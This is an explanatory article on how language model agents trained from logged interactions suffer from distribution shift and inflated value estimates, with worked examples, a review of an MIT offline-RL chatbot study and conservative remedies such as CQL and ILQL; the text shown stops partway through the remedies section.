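# Distribution shift and unreliable value estimates in language model agents trained on logged interactions

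## What does it mean for a language model agent to learn from a log?

A language model agent uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, to carry out a task over several steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, then writes a message to a user or calls a tool such as a database search, and reads what comes back. Examples include customer-service bots, coding assistants and programs that click through websites. Developers often train such agents on a log, which is a fixed record of what the agent saw in past interactions, what it said or did, and what followed. During this training, the agent does not try out new actions to see what happens. Once deployed, it writes replies and meets situations that are not in the log, and what it has learned about which replies work can be badly wrong there. Distribution shift is the term for this mismatch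 between the training data and what occurs in use.

### One conversation as data

An online shop's log might hold this conversation about a broken kettle.

| Step | History the agent reads | Agent's action | What comes back | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked | Asks for the order number | The customer sends the number | 0 |
| 2 | All of the above | Looks up the order in the shop's database | The database shows delivery 12 days ago and a 30-day refund period | 0 |
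| 3 | All of the above | Offers a refund or a replacement | The customer picks the refund | 0 |
| 4 | All of the above | Issues the refund and confirms it | The customer thanks the agent and leaves | 1 |

The history grows with every step, so the rows overlap. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) split conversations into records like these, each containing the history, the reply and the user's next message. Their records have no reward column, because ordinary conversations come without labels, expert demonstrations, comparisons or scores. The 1 in the table therefore reflects the shop's choice to count an accepted refund as a success. The shop could instead have used a star rating or whether the customer bought anything again.

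The history also leaves out parts of the situation that the agent cannot see, such as whether the customer is in a hurry or has already written a bad review. This is called partial observability, and formal treatments handle it by letting the agent's choice depend on everything said and done so far.

### Policy, return and value

At step $t$, the agent has history $h_t$, takes action $a_t$ and receives reward $r_t$. A policy, $\pi(a \mid h)$, gives the probability of each action after each history; here the policy is the language model. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, is whatever produced the agent's side of the log, and it can combine several sources. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and earlier agents as possible sources. The shop's log could easily contain two years of actions by human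 staff followed by six months of actions by an older bot.

The return is the total reward from a given step to the last step, $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the kettle conversation has a return of 1 from step 4 but only $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ from step 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is 1 from either step. Some developers don't use discounting. For example, *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses only the final reward of each interaction.

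The discussion below relies mainly on two averages of the return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines them for the state of an environment. For a language model agent, the history replaces the state.

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid h_t = h\right] \qquad Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid h_t = h,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all the ways the conversation might go if the policy $\pi$ makes the remaining choices. $V$ rates a history. $Q$ rates one particular action after that history. Each follows from the other:

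$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(h,a)\right] \qquad Q^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^\pi(h')\right]$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later, with the action and the customer's answer added.

Suppose that at step 3, offering a refund leads to success 80% of the time and offering store credit leads to success 40% of the time. The policy offers the refund 75% of the time and store credit the other 25%. With $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward of 1 for success, the two $Q$ values are 0.8 and 0.4, and $V$ is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. The refund's value is 0.1 above the policy's average, so the agent should offer it more often.

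The developer has to estimate these numbers. A value estimate is a prediction of return that a neural network has learned to make from the log. The network produces an estimate for any reply, including one that no staff member ever sent. Extrapolation error is error in the estimate for a history or reply that is rare in the log or absent from it.

The table treats a whole reply or tool call as one action, but an action can also be a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, with a special token to end the turn. They point out that treating whole replies as actions makes training require a lot of computation, because the learner has to keep generating candidate replies to compare. Both definitions of an action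 can use the same reward. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the environment acts on a command only when the command is complete, so the last token gets the reward and the earlier tokens get zero.

An agent's possible actions include tool calls as well as text. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish tool calls, which fetch information or change something outside the conversation, from text, which does not directly alter the outside world. This distinction is a little too sharp for a service agent, because the customer reacts to every sentence. An action can also be a broader choice than the wording of a reply. In *DiPS* (2026), a system for persuading residents in high-stakes situations, the agent picks one of a small set of persuasion styles at each turn, and a language model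 writes the words.

### Four ways to use the log

Suppose the log also contains a second kettle conversation. The agent asks the same sensible opening question and finds the order, but then wrongly tells the customer that the refund period is over. The customer leaves angry and the reward is 0. What an agent learns from this failure depends on the training method.

Imitation, also called behavioural cloning or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce the logged replies. It raises the probability of each logged action $a_i$ after its history $h_i$ by minimising $-\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ over the log. The loss does not include reward, so the model learns the wrong refusal as readily as the refund.

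Filtered imitation runs the same training on only the most successful interactions. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of eight language tasks for testing training methods, includes it as one of its standard baselines. The filter throws out the failed kettle conversation, including its good opening question. It also keeps any mistake in a conversation that ended well.

Preference tuning starts from comparisons. People see two replies to the same message and choose one. The developer fits a preference model that scores replies to match those choices, then trains the agent to score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the preference model and trains the agent to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from a frozen copy of the original model. Comparisons need not come from people. *Reinforcement Learning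 in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate screens by clicking and typing, describes developers who pair successful runs with failed ones. The two kettle conversations would make such a pair. In its usual form, though, preference tuning doesn't take into account what the customer does next. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a one-step problem, in which the model gets a prompt, gives one response and is finished.

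Offline reinforcement learning aims to maximise return using only the log. The developer fits estimates of $Q$ and $V$ to the logged records, then shifts the policy towards actions with high $Q$, either by choosing the highest-rated action or by raising and lowering the language model's token probabilities. The good opening question can still receive a high value, because other conversations in the log show the same history leading to a refund. Abdulhai and colleagues call this trajectory stitching, which means joining good actions from different imperfect interactions into a sequence better than any of them. *DiPS* learns in this way from a fixed set of successful and unsuccessful dialogues. The resulting policy depends on the value estimates, which tend to be too high for replies that are not in the log.

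### Online training

In online training, the agent sends its own replies, sees what follows and learns from that. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of offering store credit. It makes the offer more often, customers turn it down, and the next update lowers the estimate. An agent that learns from a log never gets this correction. It has to answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the log, and its only evidence is what other people or models did.

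Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models online with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour cycle, approximately, for its coding agent. In each cycle, the company serves the current model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks the update for regressions and releases it. The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Few companies could copy this. Cursor's separate suggestion feature, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who write that most other providers train on static datasets instead.

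Cursor also has a log between updates, but it is a few hours old and comes from almost the same model, whereas the shop's log is years old and comes from other people. Online training receives new data and offline training does not, but how far the data is from the current policy is a matter of degree.

Preference tuning can be partly offline and partly online. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, notes that developers collect a fixed set of human comparisons once, because having people judge every response costs too much. The agent can still generate new replies during training and have the preference model score them. Sun counts this as online learning because the step from one token to the next is fully known. The new text is always the old text plus one token. This is true only within a single reply, since nobody can compute what the customer will write back. To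 include the customer's responses in training, developers must use real people or a user simulator, a program that plays the customer and may do so inaccurately.

### Why developers use logs anyway

Talking to live people is expensive at the scale that training needs, and those people bear the effects of a half-trained agent's mistakes. Levine and colleagues add that a business replacing or assisting human operators can simply record the conversations its operators already have. Mistakes can be more serious when agents have tools, since a wrong action may delete a file or buy something, and may be impossible to undo. Training these agents live is also slow. Hu and colleagues put a single step on a real screen at half a second to two seconds, and a task may take 50 to 200 steps. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that conversations with users are among the most abundant data that language models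 produce, though developers throw most of this data away.

WildChat is a public example of such a log. Its makers gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models through Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning software, in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Ai2, the research institute that publishes it, lists the models as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses the larger release, WildChat-4.8M, which includes the full text of each conversation, the user's country and state, and a scrambled form of the user's internet address. After filtering, it has about 2.5 million conversations from March 2023 to July 2025. The later part has huge unexplained spikes in daily traffic, so the analysis stops at September 2024 to avoid most of them.

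In the notation above, WildChat supplies histories, replies and next messages, but no rewards. A developer can train a model to imitate the replies without adding anything to the log, but for the other three uses would first have to add a measure of success or a set of comparisons. The behaviour policy is also only partly known, because the log does not include the probabilities that the GPT models assigned to their own tokens.

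### Three kinds of shift

A formula adapted from Levine and colleagues shows where a log and later use can come apart. The probability of a whole interaction $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(h_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $p(h_1)$ describes the requests people open with, $o_t$ is whatever comes back after action $a_t$, and $P$ describes how customers and tools respond. The log follows the same formula with $\pi_\beta$ in place of $\pi$.

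Replacing $\pi_\beta$ with $\pi$ produces replies that are not in the log. The shop's staff always offered a refund or a replacement. The new agent offers a half refund and lets the customer keep the cracked kettle. This offer may work well or insult the customer, and the log contains no customer responses to it.

The policy is a factor at every step of the formula, so the agent's own replies also lead to histories that are not in the log. Staff asked one question at a time. The new agent asks for the order number, a photograph, the purchase date and the delivery address in one message, and the customer answers two of the four. Staff had asked each of these questions, but the agent now has to continue from a half-answered list, which never occurred in their conversations.

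The remaining factors, $p(h_1)$ and $P$, can change even if the agent's behavior doesn't, when it meets new tasks, new users or a later period. Say the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 after the log ends. An agent that copied the staff perfectly would still promise a refund on day 20. Agents that operate software often face this problem because, as Hu and colleagues observe, recorded demonstrations capture particular versions of an interface, while the real one is updated and redesigned.

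Coverage, meaning how well the log represents the histories and replies that the new agent will produce, can therefore be good for one and poor for the other. An agent that answers once and stops may send unfamiliar replies, but it never has to continue the conversations that follow. A longer log also improves coverage unevenly. Another year of records from the same staff would contain many more uses of the 14-day rule, but might not contain a single offer to refund half the money.

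## Why do value estimates go wrong on replies the log lacks?

Q-learning is the best-known way to learn a policy that improves on the one that produced the log. For each logged reply, it estimates the return the agent would get by sending that reply and then choosing the best available reply at every later step. The log often lacks the outcomes of those best replies, so Q-learning uses the network's own estimates instead.

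### The Q-learning target

The earlier formula for $Q^\pi$ uses $V^\pi(h')$, the value of the next history. If the agent always picks its best action, that value is the highest $Q$ among the actions available there. With $Q^*$ for values under this best policy,

$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a')\right]$$

The developer doesn't know $Q^*$, so training starts from a network's rough estimates, $Q_\theta$. Each logged step supplies a history $h$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next history $h'$. From these the developer computes a target:

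$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(h',a')$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the network's weights, which the developer updates slowly or occasionally so that the target stays fairly steady. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of $(y - Q_\theta(h,a))^2$ over the log. Using an estimate to build the target for another estimate is called bootstrapping. At the last step of a conversation there is no next history, so the target is the reward.

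In the kettle conversation, the agent offered a refund or a replacement at step 3 and received no reward for it. Suppose the network assigns a value of 0.9 to issuing the refund at step 4 and a lower value to every other action. With $\gamma = 1$, the target for the offer at step 3 is $0 + 0.9 = 0.9$.

The formula doesn't include the behaviour policy, so in principle Q-learning can use anybody's conversations. But the maximum is over every reply the agent could write, while the squared error covers only the replies in the log.

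### How the target fails on a log

Suppose that at step 4 the agent could also promise the customer a free kettle every year. No staff member ever did this, so the training loss has no term for it and no logged outcome corrects its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They also studied the simplest case, where the learner keeps a table with one cell for each history and action. They proved that the cell for an unlogged action keeps the initial value the developer gave it, and that Q-learning treats this value as if it were a real reward.

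A neural network estimates the value of the free-kettle promise from what it learned about similar replies, not from a separate cell for that reply. Since generous offers in the log usually ended well, the estimate may be high. Fujimoto and colleagues write that the estimate may be arbitrarily bad without enough similar data. Estimates for rare replies can also be wrong. If staff offered a half refund three times and all three customers accepted, the log makes the offer look certain to succeed. The training loss also gives common replies more weight, so the network may fit rare ones poorly.

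Some of these estimates are too high and others too low. The errors would do less harm if they averaged out, but taking the maximum estimate prevents this by selecting an overrated reply and passing over the underrated ones.

The inflated estimate then enters the target for the step before. Training raises the estimate at step 3 to match, the higher estimate at step 3 raises the target for step 2, and so on back to the start of the conversation. For a fixed policy and a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error, which has this form:

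$$\epsilon(h,a) = \delta(h,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon(h',a')\right]$$

The term $\delta$ is the error from this step, which arises because the log is misleading about what follows the action. The other term is the discounted average error one step later, which includes errors from later steps.

Online training would correct the estimate for the free kettle, as it would for store credit. Many online agents also relearn from saved records of their own past steps. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021) point out in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that actions from recent versions of the agent are continually added to these records. A log never changes, so the gap between its actions and the agent's can grow without limit.

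Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much an agent benefits from trying actions itself, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents simultaneously with the same algorithm and data. One agent chose the actions that produced the data, while the other only learned from the data. The second agent did much worse in every run, and its value estimates diverged. A large and varied log did not solve the problem, and neither did a million steps from an expert. The agent trained on the expert's data soon began to take actions that the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value.

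### A worked example

Suppose the agent has five candidate replies after some history, none of them in the log, and all five have a true value of 0. The network's estimates contain independent errors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is therefore right on average, but the highest of the five is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le 5} \epsilon_i\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 5x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^4\,dx \approx 1.16$$

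where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The agent expects a return of 1.16 from choosing among five replies that are all worth nothing. With a thousand candidates, the figure is about 3.24. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, simulated this set-up and found the same growth with the number of actions.

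The size of the bias depends on the kind of error. If the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, van Hasselt and colleagues show that the bias is $(m-1)/(m+1)$ for $m$ actions, which is 0.67 for five and never reaches 1. Similar replies may share errors, which makes the bias smaller. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly, but some bias remains whenever the errors differ. If the errors average zero across the $m$ actions and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high, whether or not the errors are independent. This minimum is 0.5 for five actions and $C = 1$.

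To carry the bias back over four turns, the example also assumes that every turn offers five unlogged candidates with a true value of 0, that no turn brings a reward, and that $\gamma = 1$. It assumes that the network fits the average target exactly for the logged reply, and that estimates for the five candidates rise by the same amount because the candidates resemble the logged reply. Each candidate's estimate then gets a new independent error with standard deviation 1, so every turn adds another 1.16 to the bias. The last column of the table instead assumes that training raises only the logged reply's estimate and leaves the estimates for the five candidates centred on 0.

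| Turn | Expected bias if all candidates rise | Expected bias if only the logged reply rises |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.49 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 4.65 | 1.70 |

A real network probably falls somewhere between the two columns. The numbers in both columns scale with the size of the errors. In the kettle example, where a success earns 1, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a bias of 0.17 to 0.47 at the first turn. The gap between offering a refund and offering store credit was only 0.4, so a bias at the upper end of that range could reverse the choice if it affected only one offer.

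van Hasselt and colleagues tested a remedy called Double Q-learning, in which one set of estimates selects the action and another set rates it. With independent errors, this removes the bias in the five-reply example. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the version that people commonly use with neural networks as only a partial fix, since its two networks are not fully separate. A log adds a further difficulty. Two networks that learned from the same conversations have the same gaps, and both may overrate the free-kettle promise.

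### Why text makes it worse

A video game may offer eight actions at each step, but the chatbot in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) chose among 20,000 tokens. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the expected maximum of 20,000 errors is about 4.0, not much more than for a thousand. Coverage is worse than this small increase suggests, because a long history usually occurs only once in a log, with one token after it. The estimates for the other 19,999 tokens therefore come from extrapolation.

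If an action is a whole reply, the number of possibilities is far larger. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 20,000 can form about $10^{43}$ sequences, nearly all of them nonsense. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that a network cannot feasibly rate them all. Developers can instead have a language model write a few candidates and take the highest value estimate among them. This keeps the nonsense out, but the example shows that five candidates are enough to produce a bias.

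Late rewards lengthen the chain of estimates. According to Hu and colleagues, agents that operate screens typically get a single reward for success or failure at the end of a task. If the task takes 100 steps, the first 99 rewards are 0, and the target at each of those steps is just the discounted estimate for the next one. Treating tokens as actions makes the chain even longer. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies long tasks with sparse rewards as the setting where compounding errors do the most damage. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) also describe how errors at later states spread to earlier ones and can grow.

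One partial solution is to add up the rewards from several logged steps before using an estimate, so that fewer estimates depend on other estimates. However, those rewards followed the staff's choices, which may be worse than the ones the new agent would make.

### The MIT chatbot study

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate these problems with real chat logs. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* is the first of two published versions of their work. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used offline reinforcement learning to train dialogue models on real human interactions.

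The researchers first trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and casual conversations from the website Reddit, then put them online for people to talk to. The 2019 version used 14,232 exchanges, each a user's message paired with a bot's response. By 2020 the log had 46,061 exchanges, and 45,179 were left after removing profanity, one-character responses and invalid messages. The behaviour policy was therefore a mixture of many bots that wrote quite differently from one another and from the bot that learned from them.

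Few users clicked the buttons for liking or disliking a response, so the researchers built rewards from the text. They computed 30 measures, compared them with the votes that users did give, and kept eight that matched. Four had a weight of 0.10 each:

- positive sentiment in the user's reply
- laughter in the user's reply, such as "ha" or "lol"
- positive sentiment in the bot's response
- questions from the bot, with half the score for a question word and half for a question mark

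The other four each had a weight of 0.15. Two measured how similar the bot's response was to the user's message, in wording and in meaning, and two rewarded the bot for not repeating itself within a response or across the conversation.

One pretrained chatbot was trained further with plain Q-learning, treating each token as an action. After this training, it asked a question at every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. Many of its sentences made no sense, such as "where did you say to me?"

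Extrapolation error is only part of the explanation. A bot that always asks questions does collect the reward for them, so its value estimates for questions may have been correct and the reward badly chosen. The garbled wording is better evidence of extrapolation error, because the log contained no such phrases and nothing in it could have lowered their estimates. Jaques and colleagues present the conversation as an example of overestimation, but the behaviour alone cannot show how much each cause contributed.

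Their main remedy was KL-control, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $p$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ the new policy, each token earns

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(a \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $c$ sets the balance between the reward and the penalty. Suppose the new policy gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the pretrained model gave it 0.001, the penalty is $\log(0.5/0.001) \approx 6.2$. If the pretrained model gave it 0.3, the penalty is only about 0.5. The bot can still change its style, but it pays heavily for words that the pretrained model finds very unlikely. The last term also discourages the bot from always choosing the same token.

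They tried KL-control with the usual maximum and with a softer version that they call Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum:

$$\log \sum_{a'} \exp \Psi(h',a')$$

The estimate $\Psi$ includes $\log p$, so the sum weights each token by its pretrained probability. A token with an inflated value of 5 and a probability of 0.0001 adds only $0.0001 \times e^5 \approx 0.015$, while a token with a value of 0 and a probability of 0.3 adds 0.3. An ordinary maximum over the values would have selected the inflated token.

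The other remedy used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The researchers ran the network that supplies the targets five times, with different parts switched off, and used the lowest estimate. The runs tend to disagree where data are scarce, and the lowest estimate is then well below their average. With independent normal errors, the minimum of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low, which is as large as the bias in the worked example but in the opposite direction. However, the five runs share most of their weights, so if the whole network overestimates a reply's value, all five runs will too, and the minimum will still be too high.

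For the 2020 version, 80 people recruited online chatted with the bots for at least six turns each. Each person rated seven or eight bots from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the total can range from 5 to 35. Each bot received 40 ratings. The last column shows how strongly users showed the cues that the rewards measured, relative to the average across bots.

| Bot | Total rating, with 95% interval | Diversity | Users' cues (standard deviations) |
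|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with the dropout minimum | 9.38 ± 1.31 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning limited to tokens sampled from the pretrained model | 10.17 ± 1.29 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| KL-control with the usual maximum | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

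The penalty helped much more than the dropout minimum, whose small gain is within the margin of error. But every bot that learned from the log scored below the pretrained bot. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a better starting bot, the pretrained bot again scored highest, at 18.59, and the best of the others scored 14.67. In that experiment, the dropout minimum scored slightly lower than plain Q-learning.

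The rewards explain part of this shortfall. Both KL-control bots drew more of the rewarded cues from users than the pretrained bot did, yet people rated them lower, so users' reactions were an imperfect guide to what they wanted. Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one reward at a time, using Ψ-learning, the penalty and the dropout minimum together. Their total ratings ranged from 12.05 for the bot that expressed positive sentiment to 15.48 for the bot that avoided repetition, close to the pretrained bot's 16.03. These bots all used the same learning method, so the difference of about three points between them came from the choice of reward. The researchers also suspect that the log was too small, and that the bots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it.

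### How far this applies to current models

The MIT bot had 76.6 million parameters, a memory of only five utterances and a recurrent network, which is an older design than the transformers in current language models. Today's models have billions of parameters and write fluent text, so they are unlikely to produce the same nonsense. Training methods have changed too. Hu and colleagues report that most leading screen-operating agents use methods such as PPO and GRPO, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, without taking a maximum over estimated values. GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt instead of learning value estimates.

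PPO trains a network called a critic to estimate value, using fresh responses from the current policy, so the training data covers that policy's responses much better than a log would. If the critic's estimates are still poor under these conditions, a larger model alone is unlikely to fix value estimates for unlogged replies.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often a fixed model would solve a maths problem from a partial solution. The larger critics were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between training runs. When choosing among possible next steps, a standard critic picked the best of two candidates 60% of the time, the best of four 39% and the best of eight 20%, compared with 50%, 25% and 12.5% for random guessing. An agent that acted on the highest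 of eight estimates would usually pick a step other than the best, and the estimate for that step would tend to be too high.

Shan and colleagues partly attribute unreliable value estimates to the standard critic having to produce a number in one pass through the network. They trained another critic to reason in text first, and it chose the best of eight 33% of the time. Its squared error was 20% lower than the standard critic's on problems like those in training and 49% lower on unfamiliar general science questions. However, the standard critic's error was slightly lower on the science questions than on the familiar problems, so these results don't show that unfamiliar problems always make estimates worse. The error also depends on the spread of the true values, which differs between sets of problems.

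General ability does not guarantee good value estimates either. In the same study, GPT-5 had more than twice the squared error of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic when it was simply prompted for estimates. A value depends on which model will finish the task, and a partial solution that GPT-5 could easily complete may be too hard for that model.

Late rewards are a large part of the difficulty. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested whether critics could detect if a stretch of a solution had made success more or less likely. The critics were right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one solution, a false claim cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose slightly. Every position in a solution had the same training target, the final result, so the target did not directly identify the step that went wrong.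 A critic that adds up small changes along the solution was right 52.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 50.7% for a standard critic with the same training loss. Yet training with it raised average maths scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models.

These tests involve single responses to maths problems. In tasks with many turns, the critic is often the main source of instability, according to *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026). In its experiments, some interactions stopped before the task was over, so the developer had to assign a value to the rest. Setting that value to zero led to faster learning and more successes than using the critic's estimate. Zero was often too low, but it could not pass an inflated value back to earlier turns.

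None of these studies repeats the MIT experiment with a current model and a chat log. The closest evidence that values learned from logs can work comes from phone-operating agents. *Digi-Q* (2025) learned $Q$ values entirely from logged interactions, after first fine-tuning the model to represent the screen features that matter for actions. The agent then improved by learning from the highest-rated of several candidate actions, far fewer options than the 20,000 tokens the MIT bot chose from. But *Digi-Q* predicts that the critic will need extra safeguards if the agent keeps learning online and moves far from the policy that produced the log.

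## How can value learning be kept close to the log, and does it pay?

Q-learning goes wrong on a log because its target takes the highest estimate over every possible reply, including replies that nobody has ever sent. A developer can take the maximum over fewer replies, lower the estimates for unlogged replies, or avoid the maximum altogether. Each remedy keeps the new agent's behaviour close to that of the people or models that produced the log, as KL-control did for the MIT chatbots, but the remedies differ in how much improvement they allow. In the formulas, $\hat\pi_\beta$ is an imitation model that approximates the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$.

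### Choosing among proposed replies

Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *CHAI*, had an imitation model propose the candidates. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on human bargaining conversations, generated $N$ replies to each next history $h'$, and took the maximum over those alone:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{1 \le i \le N} Q_{\bar\theta}(h', a_i), \qquad a_i \sim \hat\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid h')$$

This keeps gibberish and most strange offers out of the target. The promise of a free kettle every year could enter the target only if GPT-2 generated it. To save computation, the researchers generated five replies per logged step in advance and reused them throughout training.

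The maximum is still too high on average, as in the earlier five-reply example. The gain probably comes from smaller errors, since the network was trained on more text like the candidates.

The finished agent chooses its replies similarly. GPT-2 writes five replies, the program draws five prices, and the value network scores all 25 combinations. Always sending the highest-scoring combination gave conversations with little variety, so the agent picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp Q$.

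### Lowering the value of unlogged replies

Conservative Q-learning leaves the candidates alone and changes the training loss. For each logged step it adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q_\theta(h,a') - Q_\theta(h,a)\right]$$

The first term is large when any reply has a high estimate, and the second term subtracts the estimate for the reply that staff sent. Training therefore lowers estimates in general and raises those for logged replies back up.

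Suppose the network values a refund at 0.8, store credit at 0.4 and the free kettle at 2.0. Their shares of $\sum \exp Q$ are 0.20, 0.13 and 0.67. If staff offered the refund 75% of the time and store credit 25% of the time, the average push on each estimate is its frequency in the log minus its share:

| Reply | Frequency in the log | Share of $\sum \exp Q$ | Push on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
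| Refund | 0.75 | 0.20 | +0.55 |
| Store credit | 0.25 | 0.13 | +0.12 |
| Free kettle | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Training lowers the value estimate most for the unlogged reply whose estimate is most inflated. The squared error keeps the estimates for the two logged replies near their targets, but it doesn't constrain the estimate for the free-kettle reply.

The penalty alone is smallest when the shares equal the logged frequencies, so with a very large weight $\alpha$, the estimates would only describe how often staff used each reply, and the agent would go back to imitating staff. The sum is impractical to compute when an action is a whole reply. When actions are tokens, the sum covers only the vocabulary, and Snell and colleagues note that the penalty then takes no more computation than the ordinary loss for training a language model.

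### Estimating a good logged choice

Snell and colleagues keep unlogged replies out of the target altogether. Their method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), learns $V$ from logged replies and uses it where Q-learning uses the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma V_\theta(h')$$

If $V$ were the average of $Q$ over the logged replies, the agent would learn only what happens when everyone carries on as the staff did. ILQL aims $V$ higher by means of an expectile, which is a lopsided average. $V$ minimises

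$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim \text{log}}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(h,a) < V(h)\}\right|\,\left(Q(h,a)-V(h)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.7$, replies worth more than $V$ have a weight of 0.7 and replies worth less have a weight of 0.3.

If two equally common replies have values 0 and 1, the loss at $\tau = 0.7$ is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.7(1-V)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.3V^2$. Its derivative is zero when $0.7(1-V) = 0.3V$, so $V = 0.7$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average, 0.5. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the better of the two logged values but never exceeds it.

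Rare replies get less credit. If a fraction $p$ of the logged replies is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the same calculation gives

$$V = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

When one reply in ten is good, $V$ is 0.21 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.92 with $\tau = 0.99$.

ILQL uses the expectile only for $V$. It fits $Q$ with the plain squared error $(r + \gamma V(h') - Q(h,a))^2$, which gives an ordinary average over what followed the reply. The agent can choose its replies but not the customer's reactions, so it makes sense to value a history by the good replies and a reply by its average outcome. Suppose that promising a courier by tomorrow returns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, while promising a refund within three days always returns 0.6. The refund is the better promise, because the courier is worth 0.5 on average. A 0.7-expectile over outcomes would give the lucky outcome more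 weight, which would put the courier at 0.7 and reverse the choice.

When each token is an action, luck affects the outcome only after the token that ends the turn, when the customer reacts. Luck is harder to separate from good choices in practice than in the formulas, because a long conversation usually occurs only once in a log, with one customer reaction. The network can separate them only by pooling similar conversations.

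Snell and colleagues then turn the values into a policy without further training, by reweighting the imitation model:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \hat\pi_\beta(a \mid h)\, \exp\left(\beta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))\right)$$

The multiplier $\beta$, which is unrelated to the subscript in $\hat\pi_\beta$, sets how far the values can move the agent away from imitation. In the kettle example, staff offered the refund 75% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ the agent offers it 94% of the time.

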